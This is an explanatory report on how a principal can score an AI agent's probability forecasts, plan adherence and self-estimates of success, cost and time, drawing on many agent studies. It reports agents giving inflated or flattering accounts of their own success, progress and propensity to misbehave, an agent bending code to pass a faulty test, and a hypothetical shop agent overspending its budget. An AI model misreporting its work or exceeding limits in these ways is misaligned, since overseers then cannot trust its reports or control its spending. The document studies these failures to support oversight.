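Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happened. About 29% did in the data, so uncertainty was 0.207, the score a forecaster would get by saying 29% every time. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a miscalibration of 0.018 and a discrimination of 0.076, for a total score of 0.149. The smaller GPT-5 Mini had slightly better calibration (0.015) but worse discrimination (0.067) and a worse total (0.155), so a principal who looked only at calibration would have picked the worse forecaster.

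### How many forecasts are enough

The shop's three forecasts are weak evidence of how well the agent forecasts. If its probabilities were exactly right and the three events were independent, its mean score would still be 0.313 or worse in about 15% of months. That would happen whenever returns went over 5% (a 10% chance), or when returns stayed at or below 5% and both of the other forecasts failed (a 5.4% chance).

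To find out how many forecasts would settle the matter, take an agent that keeps saying 80% about events that happen only 60% of the time. The principal wants no more than a 5% risk of wrongly accusing an honest agent, and an 80% chance of catching an overconfident one. The usual approximation for the number of independent forecasts is:

*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) ÷ (0.8 − 0.6)]² ≈ 29

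The figures 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% chance of failing an accurate agent and the 80% chance of catching an overconfident one. The principal would collect 29 forecasts of 80% and object if 19 or fewer came true. An agent whose true rate was 80% would fail this test slightly less than 5% of the time, and one whose true rate was 60% would fail about 79% of the time.

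Smaller errors take many more forecasts to detect. By the same formula, it takes about 136 forecasts to detect that an agent says 70% when the true rate is 60%.

All of this assumes that the forecasts are independent, but forecasts for the same month seldom are. If the new packaging is flimsy, customers return more parcels, complaints and refunds rise, and the shop may lose repeat orders. Four forecasts may then fail because of one mistake about the packaging. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) had the same problem when agents stated their confidence at every step of a task. All the steps of one attempt share its final success or failure, so treating them as separate evidence made some of the results look more certain than they were.

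A standard correction divides the number of forecasts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number filed together and *r* is the correlation between their outcomes. An agent that files four 80% forecasts a month would reach 29 in just over seven months if the outcomes were independent. With a correlation of 0.5, the four count as 1.6 independent forecasts, so the same test takes about 18 months.

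Pooling several periods is the simplest way to collect more evidence, and it works best if the agent and its job stay much the same. If the operator replaces the underlying model in June, the yearly average combines the results of two different agents. The principal should record such changes and look at the results before and after each one.

An owner with ten shops could instead pool the forecasts of ten similar agents and have 40 in a month. This helps to show whether that kind of agent is overconfident, but not whether the agent in a particular shop is. The ten agents also provide less than ten times the evidence of one, because they may share a model and its biases, and a postal strike would affect all ten shops in the same week.

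### Weighting by stakes

A simple average gives a late supplier and an injured customer the same weight. Waghmare and Ziegel describe scoring rules that give more weight to outcomes that matter more, which weather forecasters and risk managers already use. For an agent's forecasts, the easiest method is to give each question a weight on day 1. If the shop's owner had decided that returns mattered three times as much as orders or the delivery date, the mean Brier score would be (0.04 + 3 × 0.81 + 0.09) ÷ 5 = 0.512.

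These weights don't change the agent's incentives. The returns question counts triple whether returns turn out high or low, so the agent still minimizes its expected penalty by stating its true belief.

Choosing the weights after the month ends can change the mean score greatly, even though the forecasts and outcomes stay the same. If the agent argued on day 30 that returns were a side issue and should count a quarter as much as the others, its mean would fall to 0.148, which is much better than 0.25.

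A principal can distort forecasts by giving them more weight if something terrible happens. Suppose an agent believes there is a 2% chance of having to recall a product, and knows that its forecast will count ten times as much if there is a recall. Its expected penalty is then lowest when it states 17%. If the principal scores forecasts only after disasters, the agent's best strategy is always to predict disaster. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) explain in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes it improper.

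A simulation of 10,000 cases compared the best possible forecast with one that was deliberately far too high. The exaggerated forecast's mean squared error was about ten times as large over all cases, but it was smaller among the cases where the result was in the top 5%. Scoring only the cases with extreme results can therefore reward exaggeration, yet this mistake is still common. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) reports that some recent comparisons of AI weather models used only the forecasts issued when an extreme event occurred, so false alarms were not penalized.

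A principal who calls a check-in after a sudden loss could easily score only the forecasts that preceded it. Reviewing those forecasts is reasonable, but the score should also include the quiet months. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping forecasts by their stated value and averaging the outcomes in each group. For example, the principal would collect every forecast that gave about a 2% chance of a recall and count how many recalls followed.

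The logarithmic score has an advantage for rare and serious harms. If a recall happens, an agent that gave it a 2% chance gets a Brier score of 0.960 and one that gave it 0.1% gets 0.998, which is almost the same, but their logarithmic scores are 3.9 and 6.9. Bracher and colleagues suggest that the logarithmic score may suit cases where a single badly misguided forecast has severe consequences.

Even so, if the agent correctly forecasts a 2% chance of a recall every month, a recall will happen about once in four years. The owner will learn little from the scores in that time, and has more to gain from asking on day 1 whether a 2% monthly chance is acceptable.

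## How is departure from a plan measured, and how often do agents depart?

Checking a forecast about orders can take just one figure from a database, but checking a plan requires a log of what the agent did, because the result often doesn't show how the agent reached it. *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for checking such logs, gives the example of two runs of an agent that answers questions about computer code. Both runs ended with the same correct answer, so a test that marked only the answer would pass both, even though the agent never looked anything up in one of them.

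There are two main ways to compare a log with a plan. A program can match the logged actions to the planned steps by fixed rules, or a language model can read both and judge how well they agree.

### Checking a log with rules

Companies compared logs with procedures before they had AI agents. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) describes the usual method, which compares a log of events with a model of the prescribed process to find where each run broke the rules and calculate its "fitness", or degree of conformance.

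The same method works for agents when the rule is precise. *MANTRA* (2026) generates tests of whether agents follow procedures. In one example, someone requests a monitor that is already in stock, so an agent that creates a purchase order for one breaks the procedure. A program can apply this rule to thousands of logs and will always give the same result for the same log.

Departure from a plan is difficult to measure because the plan is written in ordinary language and has to be matched to entries in a log. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that matches each planned step to the agent's actions and checks their order. They compared its results with two people's judgments on 100 runs from ALFWorld, a simulated household. The program's agreement, measured by kappa (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.31 with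 one person and 0.34 with the other.

That score is low, but the two people scored only 0.35 with each other. In one run, people could reasonably disagree about whether the agent kept to its plan. It had planned to put a pillow on the sofa and then fetch a second one. Instead, it found both pillows on an armchair, reached for the second straight after taking the first, and then carried them over one at a time.

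Agreement is much higher when the categories are broad. In *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026), a program sorted a coding agent's actions into phases of work, such as reading files or editing code. Two people sorted 320 of those actions without seeing the program's labels, and the kappa among all three was 0.99.

### Judging with a language model

A language model can judge whether an agent followed a loosely worded plan without anyone defining the permitted actions. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, built a set of language-model judges, one of which scores how closely an agent follows its plan. GPA stands for goal, plan and action.

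The team, most of whom work at Snowflake, tested the judges on 59 logs of agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web and reading files. People and the plan judge both scored each log from 0 to 3. The judge's scores correlated with people's at 0.917 on this scale, and the two agreed on 86.4% of the logs after the team merged the two middle scores. The judge was also fairly consistent, although *MANTRA* criticises language-model judges for their variability. Over five repeated runs, its scores had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement.

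The judge was less reliable at picking out individual errors. It caught 58 of the 65 errors that annotators classed as failures to follow the plan, but almost half of the errors it flagged were not in that class. Jia and colleagues think the judges are more precise than this suggests, because they sometimes flagged real errors that the annotators missed. They recommend the plan judge for debugging, where a person reviews each flag. A principal who penalised an agent for every flag would often penalise it for something other than failing to follow the plan.

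The plan judge also needs a written plan, and agents in only one of the team's three datasets wrote an explicit one into their logs, so the team could not use the judge on the other two. Having agents state their plan at each check-in would solve that problem. Log length is a harder problem. Many of the raw logs were too long for the judges until the team removed duplicated messages, and a month of work would produce far more text.

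For the shop, a principal could have a program check prices and invoices. A language model could read the correspondence with suppliers and point a person to the messages that show whether the agent changed supplier.

### A formula for plan compliance

Liu and colleagues wanted a single score for how closely a coding agent follows a plan with four phases. The agent should navigate to the relevant files, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch with more tests. The score combines three measures:

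**Phase compliance = planned phases carried out ÷ planned phases**

**Order compliance = largest number of planned phases that first appear in the planned order ÷ planned phases**

**Phase fidelity = planned phases ÷ (planned phases + other kinds of phase that appear)**

**Plan compliance = ∛(phase compliance × order compliance × phase fidelity)**

The last line is a geometric mean, so a low score on one measure lowers the total more than it would in an ordinary average. Each measure has a maximum of 1. Liu and colleagues illustrate the measures with two runs that departed from the plan and did not fix their bugs. The table completes the calculation on the assumption that neither run contained phases outside the plan.

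| What the agent did | Phase compliance | Order compliance | Phase fidelity | Plan compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigated, patched and submitted | 2/4 = 0.5 | 2/4 = 0.5 | 4/4 = 1 | ∛0.25 ≈ 0.63 |
| Reproduced, navigated, patched, validated | 4/4 = 1 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 4/4 = 1 | ∛0.75 ≈ 0.91 |

In the second run, the agent started reproducing the bug at step 1 and began navigating only at step 5. The other three phases came in the right order, for a score of three out of four.

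An agent that skips a phase loses points twice, for the missing phase and for the order. Agents also lose points for useful extra work. If an agent completes all four phases in order and also runs the project's existing tests, its fidelity is 4/5 and its total score is 0.93, although Liu and colleagues consider running those tests good practice. The amount of work done in a phase doesn't affect the score, so one trivial test counts as much as a thorough set.

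The formula also doesn't account for limits. The shop's agent planned two actions, changing the supplier and cutting the price, and carried out one. That gives it a score of 0.63, which the $300 it overspent on advertising doesn't change. A principal would need to count breaches of limits separately.

### How coding agents treated a plan they were given

Liu and colleagues analysed 21,120 runs in which the coding agent SWE-agent tried to fix real bugs in public software projects. They used four language models (GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small) and eight plan settings. In one setting the agent got the standard four-phase plan, in another it got no plan, and in a third the software repeated the standard plan every five steps. The other five settings removed, added or reordered phases.

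The models departed from the standard plan in different ways. Devstral-small usually carried out all four phases in order but added others. DeepSeek-V3 rarely did anything outside the plan but often left phases out or changed their order. DeepSeek-R1 complied least. GPT-5 mini tended to skip reproduction for easy bugs and to follow the plan more closely for hard ones.

Runs that fixed the bug had higher compliance with three of the four models, but the difference was statistically significant only for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1. With GPT-5 mini, the failed runs were slightly more compliant, though this could be due to chance. GPT-5 mini also tended to follow the full plan only on hard bugs, which would produce that result even if the plan helped every time.

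Changing the plan gives better evidence of its effect. When Liu and colleagues removed the plan altogether, all four models fixed fewer bugs. DeepSeek-R1 had followed the plan least, yet its success rate fell sharply, so a plan can apparently help an agent that doesn't keep to it.

Some apparent compliance with plans was habit. Without any plan, Devstral-small still went through the four standard phases in most runs. When the plan told it to patch the code *before* reproducing the bug, its order compliance in successful runs was 0.75, the score an agent gets by keeping to the usual order. When the plan left out reproduction, it generally reproduced the bug anyway. An agent can therefore score well without consulting the plan if the plan matches what it usually does.

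Overall, agents did worse with a poor plan than with no plan. For example, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small fixed notably fewer bugs when the plan left out the step of reproducing the bug. Part of DeepSeek-R1's drop in performance had little to do with planning, however. In 349 cases under that plan, it wrote its commands in the wrong format, and the resulting errors eventually ended the run.

Even the standard plan sometimes hindered the agents. Without a plan, each model fixed between 11 and 34 bugs that it had failed to fix with one, although the number was only 4 to 16 after repeated runs to allow for luck. In the cases that Liu and colleagues inspected, the plan had led the agent to write a test to reproduce the bug, but the test was faulty and the agent kept changing the code to satisfy it. With no plan, the agent skipped the test and wrote a correct patch, possibly because it had seen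 the solution in training.

Repeating the standard plan every five steps raised the success rate of all four models, but it clearly raised compliance only for DeepSeek-V3. Liu and colleagues think that a plan loses influence as error messages and file contents pile up after it. If so, an agent that reads its plan only on day 1 is likely to drift from it, and software could reload the plan every morning.

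Compliance was 13% lower on average on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of bugs that the models were less likely to have seen in training. This comparison covers only the 31 bugs that at least one of the models could fix. The two DeepSeek models in particular spent much of their effort alternating between reading files and patching them, without reaching validation.

### How often agents kept to plans they had written

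The agents in that study followed someone else's plan, but Oota and colleagues had agents write their own, which is closer to what happens at a check-in. Each agent chose a style of planning, wrote a plan and then worked one step at a time with the plan in view, though nothing forced the agent to follow it. Their program counted the plan as kept if every step it could check appeared in the planned order, even if the agent took other actions in between.

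The tests covered household chores in ALFWorld, tasks on websites in Mind2Web and WebArena, and software bugs in SWE-bench Verified. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent kept its plan.

| Tasks | Model | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 27.4 | 36.7 | 21.4 | 0.0 |
| | Qwen3.6-35B | 23.7 | 36.5 | 9.5 | 1.2 |
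| | Gemma-4-26B | 21.5 | 49.6 | 4.8 | 0.0 |
| Mind2Web | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.6 | 39.2 | 31.2 | 10.0 |
| | Qwen3.6-35B | 36.1 | 31.5 | 17.9 | 8.6 |
| | Gemma-4-26B | 28.2 | 24.8 | 13.4 | 12.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 25.4 | 25.6 | 15.5 | 21.2 |
| | Qwen3.6-35B | 23.5 | 22.3 | 13.6 | 5.9 |
| | Gemma-4-26B | 12.1 | 13.3 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| WebArena | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67.9 | 68.7 | 64.1 | 45.0 |
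| | Qwen3.6-35B | 42.2 | 59.1 | 39.7 | 18.4 |
| | Gemma-4-26B | 61.4 | 65.9 | 53.9 | 52.3 |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 22–45% for three of the benchmarks, but the full results run from 12.1% to 67.9% across all four. The program agrees only weakly with people, so any single figure is uncertain. The drop from short plans to long ones is more convincing because it appears with all three models and on all four benchmarks.

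Some of that drop is expected, because a single missed step breaks the whole plan and longer plans have more steps to miss. An agent that keeps each step 90% of the time, independently of the others, would keep 59% of its five-step plans and 35% of its ten-step plans. By the same reasoning, doubling a plan's length squares the chance of keeping it. Qwen3.6-35B kept 31.5% of its plans with four or five steps on Mind2Web, which predicts about 10% for plans twice as long, and it kept 8.6% of those. In most of the other web and coding results, the drop was also about as large as this predicts, or smaller. On ALFWorld the drop was much larger, so the agents there were less likely to follow each step of a long plan than each step of a short one.

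If a principal marks each plan only as kept or broken, agents that file detailed plans will look unreliable. Marking each line separately avoids this.

### When software enforces the plan

Software can give the agent one step at a time instead of leaving the plan in view and relying on the agent to follow it. Oota and colleagues built four versions of this software. One follows a fixed plan to the end, and another revises the remaining steps after each result. A third divides the task into sub-goals and passes them to separate workers. The fourth, called Search, carries out several complete plans from the same starting point and keeps the most promising attempt. Oota and colleagues did not score these runs for plan order, because the software determines the order.

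The success rate of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on ALFWorld rose from 48% with an unenforced plan to 92% with Search, but Search gets about three attempts at each task. When Oota and colleagues gave an agent without a plan three attempts and picked the best in the same way, it did better than with one attempt but still worse than Search.

The fixed-plan version most directly tests holding an agent to what it first wrote, and its results were mixed. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a 56% success rate with the fixed plan, compared with 84% with the version that divides tasks into sub-goals. On WebArena, the fixed plan reduced the same model's success rate from 47% to 37%. The gains from enforcement therefore depended heavily on the kind of plan enforced.

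An agent made to follow its plan in order may still not finish it. On ALFWorld, where each run had a limited number of actions, agents with a fixed plan completed 86–93% of their steps but finished the whole plan in only 54–73% of tasks. The version that revised its plan completed every step, but this was easier because it could rewrite any step it had not yet reached.

### Plans as predictions of one's own behaviour

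An agent that says "I will change the packaging supplier" is both stating an intention and predicting its own behaviour. Language models have usually been poor at this kind of prediction, which is a different skill from predicting whether they will succeed or what a task will cost.

*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) asked 15 models to predict their own answers, then tested them in a separate session. In one test, the models predicted which words they would list as associations with a given word. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On average, the models did best at predicting whether they would answer or refuse a request, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was right only 32% of the time on that test. Models more often answered requests they had expected to refuse than the reverse.

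In a third test, the models ranked questions by how hard they expected to find them. Larger models put about 70% of pairs in the right order, and smaller ones about 60%. Models with extra reasoning ability did no better than similar models without it. When Ezra and colleagues asked the models to write a question they would probably get wrong, a small Llama model wrote "What is the capital of France?" and then answered it correctly.

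Training can improve self-prediction on simple tasks. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-4o on examples of its own behaviour, and its accuracy at predicting itself rose from 32.6% to 49.4% on new sets of questions. Models trained this way also predicted themselves better than other models trained on the same examples, which suggests that a model has some information about itself that other models lack. But the questions were about short outputs, such as whether the model's next number would be even. The models struggled to predict longer outputs, such as stories.

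More recent results are discouraging. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked 12 models how often they would misbehave or make mistakes, for example by abandoning a correct answer under pressure, lying or breaking a company's policy. It then measured the correlation between the models' predictions and their actual behaviour across situations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

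| Basis for predicting a model's behaviour | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's prediction about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The same, with the model's past results on similar situations | 0.19 |
| A separate model's prediction, with the same past results | 0.28 |
| The model's prediction about itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's prediction about "capable AI agents in general", with the same questions | 0.28 |
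| Average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

The models' descriptions of themselves seem to have been flattering descriptions of AI systems in general. From a description alone, they estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour to be 15 percentage points lower than those of a generic agent. The most advanced models were not detectably better at predicting their own behaviour, although the study could not rule out a small improvement.

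An agent's statement that it will stay within its spending limit is therefore weak evidence that it will. The shop's owner would probably learn more by checking the agent's past invoices, perhaps using a different model to read them.

In these experiments, the models predicted behaviour that nobody had asked them to control, whereas an agent with a filed plan can read the plan and follow it. That requires no self-knowledge, only a reason to follow the plan and a reminder of what it contains. The results are most relevant to the parts of a plan that depend on how the agent later reacts, such as whether it will still respect the spending limit after a bad week of sales.

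### What adherence is worth to a principal

Jia and colleagues point out that an agent can follow its plan strictly without giving the user what they asked for. If the shop's agent had gone ahead with the price cut after costs rose, it would have carried out every planned action but might have lost money on every sale.

A principal cannot easily prevent this by approving only good plans, because good plans are hard to recognise. When Oota and colleagues had a language model rate plans on ALFWorld before seeing how they turned out, the ratings had almost no relationship with success, with correlations from −0.06 to 0.18 for individual groups of runs. Qwen3.6-35B succeeded most often with Search, whose plans received the lowest ratings.

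The rates at which these agents kept to their plans also can't be applied directly to an agent that works for a month. Oota and colleagues allowed at most 24 actions per run, and the bug fixes in both studies were single tasks rather than continuing jobs. The models were also smaller or older than the best available in late 2026. Over a month, an agent has more time to lose track of its plan and more legitimate reasons to change it. But a monthly plan can be a few broad lines, which are easier to follow than ten exact steps.

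Adherence still helps a principal decide how much to rely on an approved plan. A principal who approves a plan on day 1 assumes that the agent will roughly follow it. If the agent has usually completed the first four lines of its plans and dropped the rest, the principal can ask for shorter plans, put the important lines first, or schedule the next check-in sooner.

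## How well do AI agents predict their own results?

An agent can keep to its plan by rereading it, but it can't find out that way whether the plan will work. When researchers ask agents how likely they are to succeed, the answers are usually much too high. Most of this research uses programming tasks, because researchers can quickly test whether the agent succeeded.

### Predicting success

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues gave 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Each run lasted up to about 15 minutes. A second agent running on the same model as the first made the forecasts, so differences between its forecasts would come from what it had seen rather than how capable it was.

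Before the work began, the forecasting agent could read the task and the existing code but could not run anything. After the work, it could also read the finished code, though it still could not run the tests. In a third version, it had to look for bugs in the finished code before giving its estimate.

| Model | Actual success rate | Forecast before the work | Forecast after the work | Forecast after looking for bugs |
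|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

The Brier scores for these forecasts run from 0.26 to 0.77. A forecast of 50% every time would have scored 0.25, slightly better than the best of them.

The errors were mostly overestimates. Of the forecasts for tasks that failed, 62% had given at least a 70% chance of success, while only 11% of those for tasks that succeeded had given less than 30%.

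Asking more models did not help much. Before the work began, all three models expected the same result on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared expectations were correct. On a smaller set of 25 tasks, Kaddour and colleagues had GPT and Gemini judge each other's code as well as their own. Both models judged GPT's code more favourably, and both were overconfident about their own code and each other's.

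Forecasts made before the work tended to separate successes from failures slightly better than those made after it. AUROC was 0.62 before and 0.58 after for GPT, 0.64 and 0.55 for Claude, and 0.53 and 0.51 for Gemini. This is odd because the later forecaster had the same information as the earlier one, plus the finished code.

A possible explanation is that plausible code makes forecasters more confident. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The forecaster that saw only the task gave it a 45% chance of success, because the agent would have to know the exact name of an option in the underlying software without looking it up. The forecaster that read the finished code gave it 82% because the logic seemed sound, but the code failed. With finished code to read, a forecaster can just check whether the answer looks right instead of thinking about what makes the task hard, as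 it has to before the work is done.

However, the difference may be due to chance. With 100 tasks and as few as 22 successes, the 95% interval for GPT's AUROC runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. The other models' intervals overlap just as much. All three differences are in the same direction, but that would happen by chance one time in four if the results were independent, and they may not be, because the three models worked on the same 100 tasks.

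Looking for bugs reduced overconfidence for every model. GPT's estimates fell by 11 percentage points on tasks that succeeded and 12 on tasks that failed, so GPT had become more pessimistic in general rather than finding bugs. Claude's estimates fell by 8 points on successes and 16 on failures, and Gemini's by 5 and 18. This suggests that those two models found some real bugs, but neither difference is statistically significant.

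Lowering every forecast improves accuracy only when the agent usually fails. If the shop's agent met nine in ten of its deadlines and forecast accordingly, taking 12 points off each forecast would reduce accuracy. Looking for bugs also cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary review.

### Forecasts and progress reports during the work

To test whether an agent notices when a job is going badly, Kaddour and colleagues had the forecasting agent read the unfinished work at three points. Claude's average estimate of the chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three quarters, which was below its actual success rate of 27%. The estimates from GPT and Gemini also fell, but less sharply.

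Confidence fell about as much in runs that went on to succeed as in runs that failed, so a drop in confidence would have been little help to a principal deciding which jobs to stop.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found the opposite trend in confidence in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* They gave 499 programming tasks to ten OpenAI and Anthropic models, counting different reasoning settings separately, and asked each model to estimate its chance of success after every action. All the Claude Sonnet models, including Sonnet 4.5, became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident. Four of the ten were significantly better at separating successes from failures at the end than at the start.

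In that experiment the working agent judged its own progress, while in the other a separate agent read the record. This might explain the opposite trends, but the tasks and most of the models also differed. A principal can't assume that an agent's confidence will drift in a particular direction and has to check that agent's own record.

*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models: GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiMo v2.6 Pro. Each controlled a simulated person in a house and attempted 100 tasks, from waving to finding a mop, cleaning a stain and sitting down. The models had up to 15 rounds of decisions in the longest tasks. In about half the runs, the simulator disrupted the work at least once, for example by making the agent drop what it was holding.

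Before starting, the models generally expected to complete nearly everything. Their forecasts of the final result became more accurate as they worked, and all eight models judged the result more accurately after finishing than before starting. But they became worse at judging how much they had already done, and late in the work they overestimated it by 10.6 to 22.0 percentage points.

These trends can coexist because forecasting gets easier as fewer steps remain, while judging progress gets harder. Progress is easy to judge at the start, when nothing is done, but later some requirements are met, others are not, and some that were met no longer are. In one run, the agent dropped the bread it was supposed to eat. The model took the agent's empty hand as a sign that it had eaten the bread, although the bread was in view on the floor.

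When a model wrongly reported progress and changed its forecast at the same time, the share of the task it expected to complete rose by 30.6 percentage points on average, and the accuracy of its forecasts fell by 27.3 points.

The shop's agent could make the same kind of mistake by counting the new supplier as settled because of a contract signed on day 5, even though the supplier withdrew on day 8. A principal who checks in halfway through the month should therefore ask for current evidence of each item the agent reports as done, including those from earlier reports.

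Yang and colleagues found better discrimination than the programming study did. Before the work began, the models' confidence separated correct forecasts from incorrect ones with an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.87. The mix of very easy and fairly hard tasks probably made them easier to separate. After the work, the AUROC was higher for five models and lower for three, so forecasts made with less information do not always discriminate better.

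Larger or newer models do not always assess themselves more accurately. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged its progress and final results more accurately than the larger Sonnet 5.5 did. Barkan and colleagues asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks. Every model was overconfident, but most separated successes from failures better than chance. The more capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to separate successes from failures better, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

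### Why the same agent can succeed one day and fail the next

It is not always possible to predict whether an agent will succeed, because the same agent can succeed at a task in one run and fail in another. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave agents 5 to 20 minutes to complete scientific tasks, such as predicting how RNA molecules fold, using published specialist models. They ran each configuration five times. In 42% of configurations, the agent finished in some runs and ran out of time in others, even though the model, instructions and time limit were the same.

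If a configuration finishes three runs in five, the best forecast for each run is about 60%, even though it will look wrong whenever a run doesn't finish. There is therefore reason to doubt an agent that always forecasts close to 0% or 100%.

In half of the configurations, the agents had to submit an expected score with their work. Wiedmann and colleagues measured the error as a share of the gap between what the model could score alone and what the specialist model could. On the three tasks where the specialist was better, the largest Qwen3.5 model overestimated its score by about 9% of the gap and Step-3.7-Flash by 7%, while Claude Sonnet 5 underestimated by about 2%.

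These errors are small, but the agents made the estimates after doing the work and only when they finished in time. In the main experiments, which used three sizes of Qwen3.5, 19% of runs ended without an answer. An agent asked at the start to predict its score would also have had to allow for the chance of ending without an answer.

The agents estimated their scores better when they had a full recipe for the task or a tool that could score a draft. The scoring tool reduced the average overestimate from 9% to 0.2% of the gap for the middle-sized Qwen model, and from 7% to 3% for Step-3.7-Flash. Telling agents to verify their work had little effect, and about three quarters of runs checked only the format of the answer.

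An agent working for a shop can't look up next month's orders, but its principal can give it the order history, the returns log and the dates of past supplier changes. These records are likely to improve its forecasts more than an instruction to think carefully.

The same study shows that an agent can also underrate itself. On a set of astronomy questions, the main models scored about 97% when they answered directly, while the specialist model available to them scored 67%. The agents used the specialist in 99.8% of runs and scored close to 67%. A principal might catch a choice like this on day 1 by asking the agent to forecast its results with and without an outside tool or contractor, provided that the agent doesn't also overrate the outside help in its forecasts.

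### Cost and time

A principal wants to know in advance what a task will cost as well as whether the agent will succeed. Companies usually charge for a model by the token, so an agent that runs for a month can run up a large bill. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate how many tokens they would need for each of 500 programming tasks. They tested Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, Qwen3-Coder, Kimi K2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The agents could inspect the code and run commands before answering.

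All eight models tended to underestimate their own use. The highest correlation between estimated and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimates of its own output. That is enough to identify some of the high-use tasks in advance, but not to set a budget for an individual task.

Estimates were especially low for input, the text an agent reads. A likely reason is that the agent rereads its whole conversation at every step. If each of 50 steps adds 2,000 tokens, the conversation grows to 100,000 tokens, but the agent reads about 2.5 million in total. An agent that counted only the new tokens would underestimate its input by a factor of about 25.

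Making the estimate also cost money. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 used more than twice as many tokens to predict a task's cost as to do the task. Sonnet 4.5's predictions used about a third as many tokens as the task, and GPT-5.2's used less than 6% as many. A principal who asks for a careful forecast should therefore limit what the agent may spend on it.

Part of the error was unavoidable. When Bai and colleagues ran the same agent on the same task four times, the run that used the most tokens typically used about twice as many as the run that used the fewest. Human experts' ratings of how long a task would take a programmer also predicted token use only weakly.

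The leading models erred in the opposite direction when estimating how long they would take to complete tasks. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked four models how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks, most of which took between 1 and 90 seconds. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the actual duration, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. Two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, tended to underestimate, and their estimates had no significant correlation with the actual times.

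A model learns from its training text how long tasks take people, but it can't observe its own speed, which also depends on the hardware. The larger models seem to have estimated roughly the time a person would need for work they finished in seconds. GPT-5's estimates became more accurate when it had to reason for longer, apparently because the work then took closer to the time it had predicted.

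Garikaparthi also tested six jobs with several steps, such as building a web page. GPT-5 finished each in 41 to 75 seconds, but its advance estimates were 6 to 26 times the actual time. GPT-4o took about ten minutes on each of four jobs, and its advance estimates for those were 0.4 to 2 times the actual time. These closer estimates did not reflect a better ability to judge time, because after finishing, GPT-4o estimated that the same jobs had taken about 30 seconds or less.

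Six jobs are too few for a precise estimate of the error, and none of the tasks involved waiting for other people. Whether the shop agent's forecast of a new supplier by day 15 comes true depends mostly on how quickly people answer emails, sign contracts and deliver boxes. Training data includes a great deal about such delays, so models may estimate them better than their own computing time.

The agents underestimated token counts, while the leading models overestimated time. A principal therefore needs to keep a separate record for each kind of forecast, because a single correction, such as adding 50%, won't work for all of them.

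### Comparing the agent with a baseline

A principal may learn as much from past results as from the agent's own forecast. Ouyang and colleagues compared agents' estimates of their own token use with the median of similar past runs and with forecasts from TokenCast, a statistical model the researchers built that updates its forecast as the work proceeds. The table shows the average error on programming tasks, in thousands of tokens. Forecasts made during the work cover only the tokens still to be used.

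| Model doing the work | Before: agent's estimate | Before: past median | Before: TokenCast | During: agent's estimate | During: past median | During: TokenCast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 152 | 179 | 144 | 126 | 130 | 80 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 139 | 171 | 151 | 122 | 133 | 89 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 164 | 193 | 158 | 132 | 151 | 70 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 195 | 232 | 213 | 158 | 177 | 106 |
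| Qwen3.8-27B | 221 | 284 | 192 | 173 | 198 | 124 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 265 | 302 | 272 | 214 | 218 | 152 |

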